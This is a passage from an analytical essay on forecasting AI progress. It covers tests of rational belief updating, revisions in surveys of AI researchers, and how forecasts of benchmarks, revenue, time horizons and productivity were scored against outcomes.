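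*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of whether forecasters update rationally. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If forecasters are rational, their movement should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty.

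The reason takes one line of algebra. Let p be today's probability and p′ tomorrow's. A rational forecaster's average expectation of p′ is p, since anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow ought to be more confident already. It follows that:

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Once a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole path equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

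For the path above, the expected movement is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The actual movement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, more than twice as much.

A forecast that moves more than expected doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted, because rational people's forecasts often do this. Someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, with an expected movement of 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.3125. Half the time, then, a rational observer's forecast moves about 1.7 times as much as expected. For a forecast that starts at 20%, the mathematics alone allows a rational person's forecast to move by 0.34 or more up to 47% of the time.

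It takes many such paths to reveal a bias. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in a draft of the same paper, advise using their main test only when the movements in the data add up to at least 3. Nine independent paths identical to the one above would just meet that minimum, and the excess would be barely statistically significant at the 5% level. But nine forecasts that all jumped because of the same model release would not be independent, so they would provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one path than of nine.

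The draft applies the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 forecasters gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Random errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecast of 50%. Forecasters who moved too much in one half of a year also tended to do so in the other, which suggests a lasting habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal. The forecasters were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

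Forecasts can move too much because people overreact, treating each piece of news as stronger than it is, or because they neglect the base rate, giving too little weight to what they knew before the news. Forecasts can move too little when people underreact to news or cling to an earlier view. The test misses some mistakes. Someone who starts with a badly wrong probability but responds sensibly to news will usually pass, and the test counts changes from exactly 50% as neither too large nor too small.

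A simpler test may work better for breakthroughs. Augenblick and Rabin note that if people overreact and soon correct themselves, checking whether each change in a forecast tends to reverse the one before is more effective. Researchers could choose a set of questions, record forecasts a week before and a week after each major AI result, and ask again three months later. If forecasts rise by 20 points on average and then fall by 8, about 40% of the first reaction was excessive. Researchers would need data from many breakthroughs, because later news can move forecasts for good reasons.

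### The 13-year revision

The best-known revision after a breakthrough came from surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival systems had appeared in between. The change was statistically significant, and a different sample probably doesn't explain it, because researchers at newly added conferences held similar opinions to the others. Over the previous six years, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Small changes to the code and data cleaning were enough to shift the 2022 result by the same amount, from the originally published 2059 to 2060.

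We can't test whether a thirteen-year shift in a forecast date is excessive without knowing how uncertain the forecasters were. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of changes in an expected value could come from a rational person who faces a wide enough range of outcomes. Probabilities don't have this problem because they always lie between 0% and 100%.

We can roughly convert the dates into probabilities. The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which suggests about 35% by 2047. A year later, the figure for 2047 was 50%. The squared change is 0.15², or about 0.02. A rational forecaster who starts at 35% should expect squared changes to total about 0.23 before the question resolves, so this revision was about a tenth of the expected total.

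A median date can jump even when beliefs hardly change. Suppose a researcher thinks high-level machine intelligence will arrive around 2040 if current methods are enough and around 2080 if they aren't. If the researcher gives the first possibility a 45% chance, the median is about 2080. If good news raises that chance to 55%, the median falls by about 40 years, to around 2040.

A large change in probability can also be right if the evidence is strong. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI, forecasters probably respond too much to an impressive demonstration and too little to a technique that suddenly works on hundreds of tasks. We can't tell from the size of a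 revision whether a forecaster overreacted or underreacted.

The rest of the survey gives mixed evidence. Researchers' dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, with 21 earlier and 11 later, and the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved by two years. The small shift in task dates is weak evidence that researchers got excited only about the distant future, because most of the tasks were expected within ten years and their dates had less room to move. Of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also covered, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, which is hard to explain by growing excitement alone.

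Rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest underreaction, meaning that the previous revisions were too small. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. These methods all respond to the same advances, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

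### The panel's shift from 2025 to 2026

Surveying the same people twice avoids the problem of a changing sample. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

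These are expected values, so we need to compare their shifts with the spread of the forecasts. In 2026 the experts' average forecast gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Even if the remaining 30% was all on level 7, the variance was about 0.95. The squared shift was 0.04 for the experts and 0.15 for the superforecasters, so neither group's average moved much relative to its uncertainty.

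Individual forecasts moved far more than the averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Those changes alone make the average squared movement per person more than 0.26, over six times that of the experts' average. Some people may have learned things that pointed in opposite directions, while others may have answered a hard question differently after nine months, which would count as excess movement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare each person's movement with the change in that person's own uncertainty, and two rounds are too few to learn much about any one person.

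### How wording and averaging move the date

Survey dates also depend on how researchers ask the question and combine the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from the 2023 survey, in which people asked for probabilities gave later forecasts than people asked for dates. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, while those asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years.

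Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. They also tried a less direct method, asking researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they began working in it. Assuming the same rate of progress, the median time remaining was 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

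The answers then have to be combined. If three experts give 5%, 10% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%, and neither describes the group well. The mean gives more weight than the median to the few people who expect the event very early and, for later years, to the few who still doubt it, so it produces a wider spread of dates.

Averaging forecast dates works badly. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and their mean dates were always later than the medians because extreme answers could only be late. In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate of the time until all occupations had a 50% chance of being automatable was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

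Adamczewski argues that the questions about tasks and occupations are similar enough to pool, and prefers the median of the probabilities to the mean, though with very low confidence that it is better. The choice of curve for each person's answers made little difference to the results, but the other choices changed them greatly.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
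|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The median date in the last row is 26 years later than in the first, although nobody changed an answer. That gap is twice the size of the revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The revision is still informative because both surveys used the same wording and method. A reader who compared 2060 from the first survey with 2073 from the pooled analysis would wrongly conclude that researchers had become more pessimistic.

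Readers mostly see only one of these results. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either question. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is much earlier than the date for occupations, and the seventh gave both.

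## What the scored forecasts show

Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts about AI and later checked them. Most forecasters underestimated both what AI systems would be able to do and how much AI companies would earn. Their forecasts of AI use at work were more accurate, and they correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. They overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

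### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute analysed those 38 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

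Four of the answers concerned AI's results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad in 2024, a silver-medal standard, and 35 in 2025, a gold (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

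| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose the percentages are the chances each group gave to progress at least this fast. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50%. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters about once in 1,000 tries, and as low as the experts about once in 25. But general advances in language models raised scores on all of these tests. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would rise to about one in ten for the superforecasters' average and one in four for the experts'. The experts may therefore just have been unlucky, while the superforecasters were probably too sure that progress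 would be slow.

The experts' better result on AI may not mean that they understood it better. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be hopeful about it, and so score better when it does well and worse when it doesn't.

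Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both methods do well on such questions. Their success therefore doesn't show that extrapolating trends would have predicted the olympiad gold. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than continuing the trend.

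### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The next group of forecasters was much more bullish. In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited most respondents through its newsletter and X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

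The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. SWE-Bench Verified tests repairs to real software, Cybench tests hacking skills, and OSWorld tests simple office work on a computer.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
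| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The miss on OSWorld was almost twice as large as the one on SWE-Bench Verified in percentage points, but about equal in odds, which are a fairer measure near the top of a scale. The forecast odds were too low by a factor of 1.8 on OSWorld and too high by a factor of 1.7 on SWE-Bench Verified. The only bad miss was on Cybench, where the odds were too low by a factor of 2.8. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and suggests this happened because some people didn't extend the existing trend and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

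The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after that had already seen more than half of the year's rise.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gives little reason to trust either group about HLMI. Someone can also expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close HLMI is.

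### The expert panel and the doubling trend

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the survey on science in August and September 2025. The experts were computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy think tanks. They had more varied backgrounds than AI Digest's respondents and did worse at forecasting benchmark scores.

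Todd made his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath as a member of this panel, and most other members expected less. AI passed 32% about a year early, reaching 40% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 also scored 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, far above the experts' median forecast of 14%. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved one each. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would still get five or more right about 5% of the time, so the experts' forecast was probably too low, but this result is weaker evidence of that than the FrontierMath result.

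The panel's forecasts of time horizons show more clearly how the errors arose. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, put the longest at 30 minutes and noted that this figure had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would have reached three hours in about a year and a half.

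The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what it would be at the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gives almost exactly 3.5 hours by 31 December, so the panel had in effect continued the old trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

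The trend had sped up well before this, and the panel could have known it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that METR's time horizons for 50% success were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Starting from 1.5 hours, the faster rate gives 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. Todd forecast six hours, and wrote in October that this seemed on track. Extrapolating the trend worked well here, but the forecaster had to choose which years to measure it over.

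Greenblatt had earlier made a mistake in the other direction. He had seen fairly strong arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing one kind of training. Progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. He had taken the possibility seriously but had not made it his median forecast, so the mistake counts only mildly against him. It does show that people who expected a sudden jump during these years could also be wrong.

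### Nearly everyone missed the mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the next survey in the series run by AI Impacts. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In the autumn 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 27 years away, or about 2050. The estimate therefore moved about four years later during a year in which AI improved rapidly at mathematics. Different people answered the two surveys, and the shift may be noise, but the medians give no sign that researchers came to expect this result sooner.

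AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Aaronson discussed came two months later. The forecasters had been asked about one famous problem, but many other results came that year. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart and had been open since 1946. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that AI resolved two more conjectures in the last days of July, one 30 years old and the other a 153-year-old conjecture by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. By October AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

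The expert panel's forecast looks much better than the researchers' on this question, but the difference comes mostly from how far ahead each group was forecasting. In *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, Bazir reports that the panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. If we spread that 20% evenly, about 4% falls in the first year, when the event happened. Spreading the researchers' 50% evenly up to 2054 puts about 3% on the period before September 2026. Todd's forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027, and the same calculation gives about 3%.

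The panel was badly divided, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. Even an expert at 81% would have given the first year only about 5% if they had spread the probability evenly. We don't know how the experts would have spread their probabilities, but many would have put less on the early years because the problems had resisted mathematicians for so long, and the outcome would then have surprised them even more.

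Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who saw the progress in mathematics coming. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In 2020, the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made a cruder prediction that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on only two data points, and that the estimate now looks too cautious. This doesn't show that two data points are enough, because we tend to remember the extrapolations that turned out right.

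Todd says his forecast missed partly because he assumed, as many others did, that there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. This was Mitchell's warning about benchmarks applied to mathematics, and in this case it made the forecast worse.

### Measuring progress against a scenario

Most forecasts are about one number on one date. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might develop until machines far surpass people. It contained dozens of claims that people could check, about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and much else. To combine them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, used a "pace of progress" multiplier. The idea is roughly:

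pace = time the scenario took to reach today's actual level / time that has actually passed

Suppose a benchmark score has taken ten months to reach a level that it reached after six and a half months in the scenario. The pace is then 65%. A pace of 100% would mean that progress exactly matched the forecast, and a higher pace would mean that progress was faster than forecast.

In February 2026, the two authors estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later added that by July, with more data, the figure was more like 75%. At 75%, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. The scenario had AI automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and dividing them by 0.75 moves it to between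 August 2027 and the end of 2028.

The results behind the single figure vary widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, so progress was about a fifth of the predicted pace if the scenario's rise was steady. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the intended pace, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, because the graph contained an error.

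The average also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories, so that ten forecasts about one subject would not outweigh a single forecast about another, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably considered this the worse method, but the choice of method changed the result as much as the five months of new data between February and July.

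In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on metrics and method. By then the project had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, because their dates had passed long before. SWE-Bench Verified was one of the forecasts that had been furthest behind, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from dropping it. The project had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which put that measure behind schedule from the start and accounts for some of the remaining slowness.

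They are more credible because they published the calculations and the graph error, and because their results suggested that the scenario was too fast. But they were scoring their own work, and some of the scoring required judgement. They conceded that a chapter set in mid-2026, in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, was "more of a miss".

*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. Long delays are easier to imagine than very early arrivals, so the median date is later than the most likely one. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace human programmers was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. Progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace therefore shows that the scenario was too fast, but not that its authors were overconfident.

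In autumn 2026, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's effect on the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive of their own model's forecasts.

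That comparison rests on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had checked and largely confirmed METR's findings, but thinks people are now updating too quickly. His reasons include that some of the acceleration probably comes from companies having more computing power for experiments. He also notes that faster AI research doesn't mean the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in every other field, which may require data that are slow to collect. AI research may turn out to be faster than the scenario predicts, and superintelligence may still arrive later.

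### Revenue

Revenue forecasts were too low even among people who expected AI to transform the world. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because a company can't earn it by training a model on the test questions.

AI Digest's respondents forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI would together have $16 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found little sign in the respondents' explanations that they had confused annualised revenue with the year's total. The survey's outdated starting point is a better explanation. It put current revenue at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

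Half of the survey's most striking miss came from the question, which gave forecasters a stale starting figure, and half came from growth that was faster than they expected. The forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure in the survey. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion. The stale figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4, and the faster growth made it too low by another factor of 1.4.

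A year later, forecasters with better data made a similar mistake. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the two had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* was too fast on most measures but too slow on revenue. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. That figure fits the $16.8 billion Anthropic reported for the third quarter.

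Forecasts of revenue and valuations can also be too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and in October he thought it might be his only forecast that was too high. Valuations also rose more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, whereas companies in the scenario reached that value in June.

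### Use at work, and a trial of programmers

Most of the expert panel forecast that AI would assist around 4% of people's work by the end of 2025. Todd reports that the actual figure was 5.7%. That is more than 40% higher than the forecast, but a difference of less than two percentage points, and it was within Todd's own range. The panel's forecast for 2030 is 18% of working hours, which would require growth of about 26% a year from the 2025 figure.

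*AI 2027* also did well on early adoption, because it did not assume that people would use whatever companies released. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food or open a spreadsheet, but would struggle to attract many users. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this correct. They also considered their prediction that coding agents would work with increasing autonomy broadly right, though people gave those agents instructions through workplace chat programs less than the scenario implied.

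People can use AI a great deal without getting much faster, as METR found in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, on open-source projects they knew well. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research*.

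This trial is the clearest example in the record of people expecting too much of AI. The forecasters knew the work, the tasks took only hours, and random assignment rules out the explanation that they had kept AI for harder jobs. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because only 16 people took part. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* gives a confidence interval from 2% longer to 39% longer. The trial also tested only the AI tools of early 2025, on large projects where the programmers already knew what they were doing and AI had the least to add.

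From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and a larger group of 57 programmers, who worked on more than 800 tasks (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). METR estimates that programmers who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI (working 1.22 times as fast), and new recruits 4% less (1.04 times as fast). The intervals around both estimates include a slowdown of up to 9%.

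The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% admitted holding back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for 50 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the time overall. If the programmers hold back 30 of the tasks on which it helps, METR sees only the other 70, on which AI saves 14% of the time. Many programmers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time per task no longer showed how much they got done.

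METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The original finding holds for its time and setting, but quoting it as a fact about AI today is the opposite mistake. The discovery that people misjudge how much AI helps them has lasted better, and is a reason to discount surveys in which employees estimate their own gains, like the Anthropic poll that suggested a fourfold gain.

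### Jobs, growth and public concern

Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and as of October 2026 it had not. The forecasts have done best in this area, but it was also the easiest, because GDP and employment normally change slowly. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI and predicted no change would have done equally well. The result is evidence against the view that rapid progress on benchmarks would quickly show up in the whole economy. It doesn't show whether the effect will stay small, since the most capable systems have existed for only a few months.

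Forecasts of public concern about technology were clearly too high. AI Digest's survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The figure was around 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few people forecast more than 5%, because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public.

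*AI 2027* used the same kind of measure and made the same mistake. The AI Futures Project calls public salience its "biggest predictive error", but wonders whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seems to get much more attention than it did a year ago. That sounds like an excuse, but it may be partly true, since someone who worries about AI every day but worries more about the cost of living would not appear in this statistic. Even so, the forecasters had seen the question before they answered it, and they probably overestimated how much other people think about AI because they think about it so much themselves.

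Forecasts about danger had mixed results. Respondents to the same survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official assessment of its models' cybersecurity risk during 2025, a 65% chance that it would do so for the risk of models acting autonomously, and a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' Brier score is 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge their accuracy. The outcomes also depended on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework before the year ended, so nobody could score that forecast.

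### Comparing the forecasters

Todd's October 2026 comparison is the only one that compares company leaders, whose forecasts were slightly too fast, with the other groups, whose forecasts were all too slow. The general public and the superforecasters were among the furthest behind. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18, which gives a pace multiplier of 33% to 100%. *AI 2027*, at 65% to 75%, falls in the middle of that range. Todd calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, which is fair over 18 months of progress, but a wait of 18 months instead of six could matter much more to a customer who had planned around the product.

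The groups also answered different questions. Superforecasters gave numbers for fixed dates, while the leaders made remarks in interviews that someone then had to interpret. Todd chose which remarks and results to compare, and he was arguing that people complain too much about hype. To his credit, he reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges and that he badly underestimated the other two. The AI Forecast Ledger's verdict on famous predictions is much harsher, largely because it covers different statements.

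Unfinished questions also bias the record towards "too slow", because a forecast that was too low can be proved wrong before the deadline, while one that was too high has to wait for it. The panel's FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2026, for example, already count as misses. This bias doesn't affect AI Digest's survey, because nearly all its questions had the same deadline and were resolved together. The survey's benchmark forecasts were about as balanced as any, but its respondents were also unusually bullish, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the shared deadline and how much from their views. The bias is also too small to explain the errors in the mathematics forecasts, since a problem that AI has already solved will still be solved in 2030.

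The forecasts also overlap, so there are fewer separate surprises than forecasts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue appears in the AI Digest survey, the panel's forecasts, *AI 2027* and Todd's comparison, and FrontierMath appears in three of the four. Much of the progress since late 2024 came from training models like o3 to reason at length before they answer, so someone who underestimated that method would have been too low on mathematics, coding and revenue. AI forecasting has no record comparable to the one in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), which describes research on about one million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. That many questions let the researchers show that stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though some important subjects had a consistent bias.

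The evidence from earlier forecasts is inconclusive. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of researchers with what AI had done since, and judged the experts' timing overall "just right". But Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both findings can be correct, because the milestones also included tasks such as folding laundry and playing *Angry Birds*, which AI had still not mastered. The experts' timing could therefore be right on average even if their forecasts about language were far off.

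Some overconfidence can be detected before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in the coming years, such as how an AI would rank in a programming contest. Readers could give ranges as wide as 0% to 100%, but their ranges on the contest question were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right whatever happened. At least 40 in every 100 readers were therefore too sure of themselves, although nobody could yet tell whether they had expected too much or too little of AI. Every other question showed the same problem to some degree.

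The persuasion tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Whoever proves more accurate may not deserve much more trust in their forecasts for the rest of the century, because the Forecasting Research Institute has so far found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how large they think the long-term risks are.

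## How forecasts are corrected

Forecasters who know their usual mistakes can allow for them next time. They can check a forecast against the past rate of progress, similar cases, other people's forecasts or their own record. Correcting a forecast this way can improve it, but can also make a good forecast worse.

### Continuing the trend

A forecaster who uses a trend baseline starts from the past rate of progress and departs from it only for a stated reason. This guards against overreacting to a breakthrough, because one striking result hardly changes a trend fitted to many results.

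AI forecasts often use the trend in time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports for the leading public models. In January 2026, the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, and the trend since 2019 pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls raising this estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours.

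By early March METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because models had solved nearly all the tasks and few of the tasks were long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's January forecast, but METR was by then using new, harder tasks, so we can't tell whether Cotra was wrong in January or in March.

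The answer also depends on which years' trend the forecaster extends. METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. By early 2026 the estimate was closer to ten times a year, and *METR Time Horizons* expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment and colleagues' figure for November, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still about ten times a year. From a time horizon of 27 hours, a year of growth leads to about 90 hours at the old rate and 270 at the new one.

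The growth rate seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, which makes the faster growth since then more impressive.

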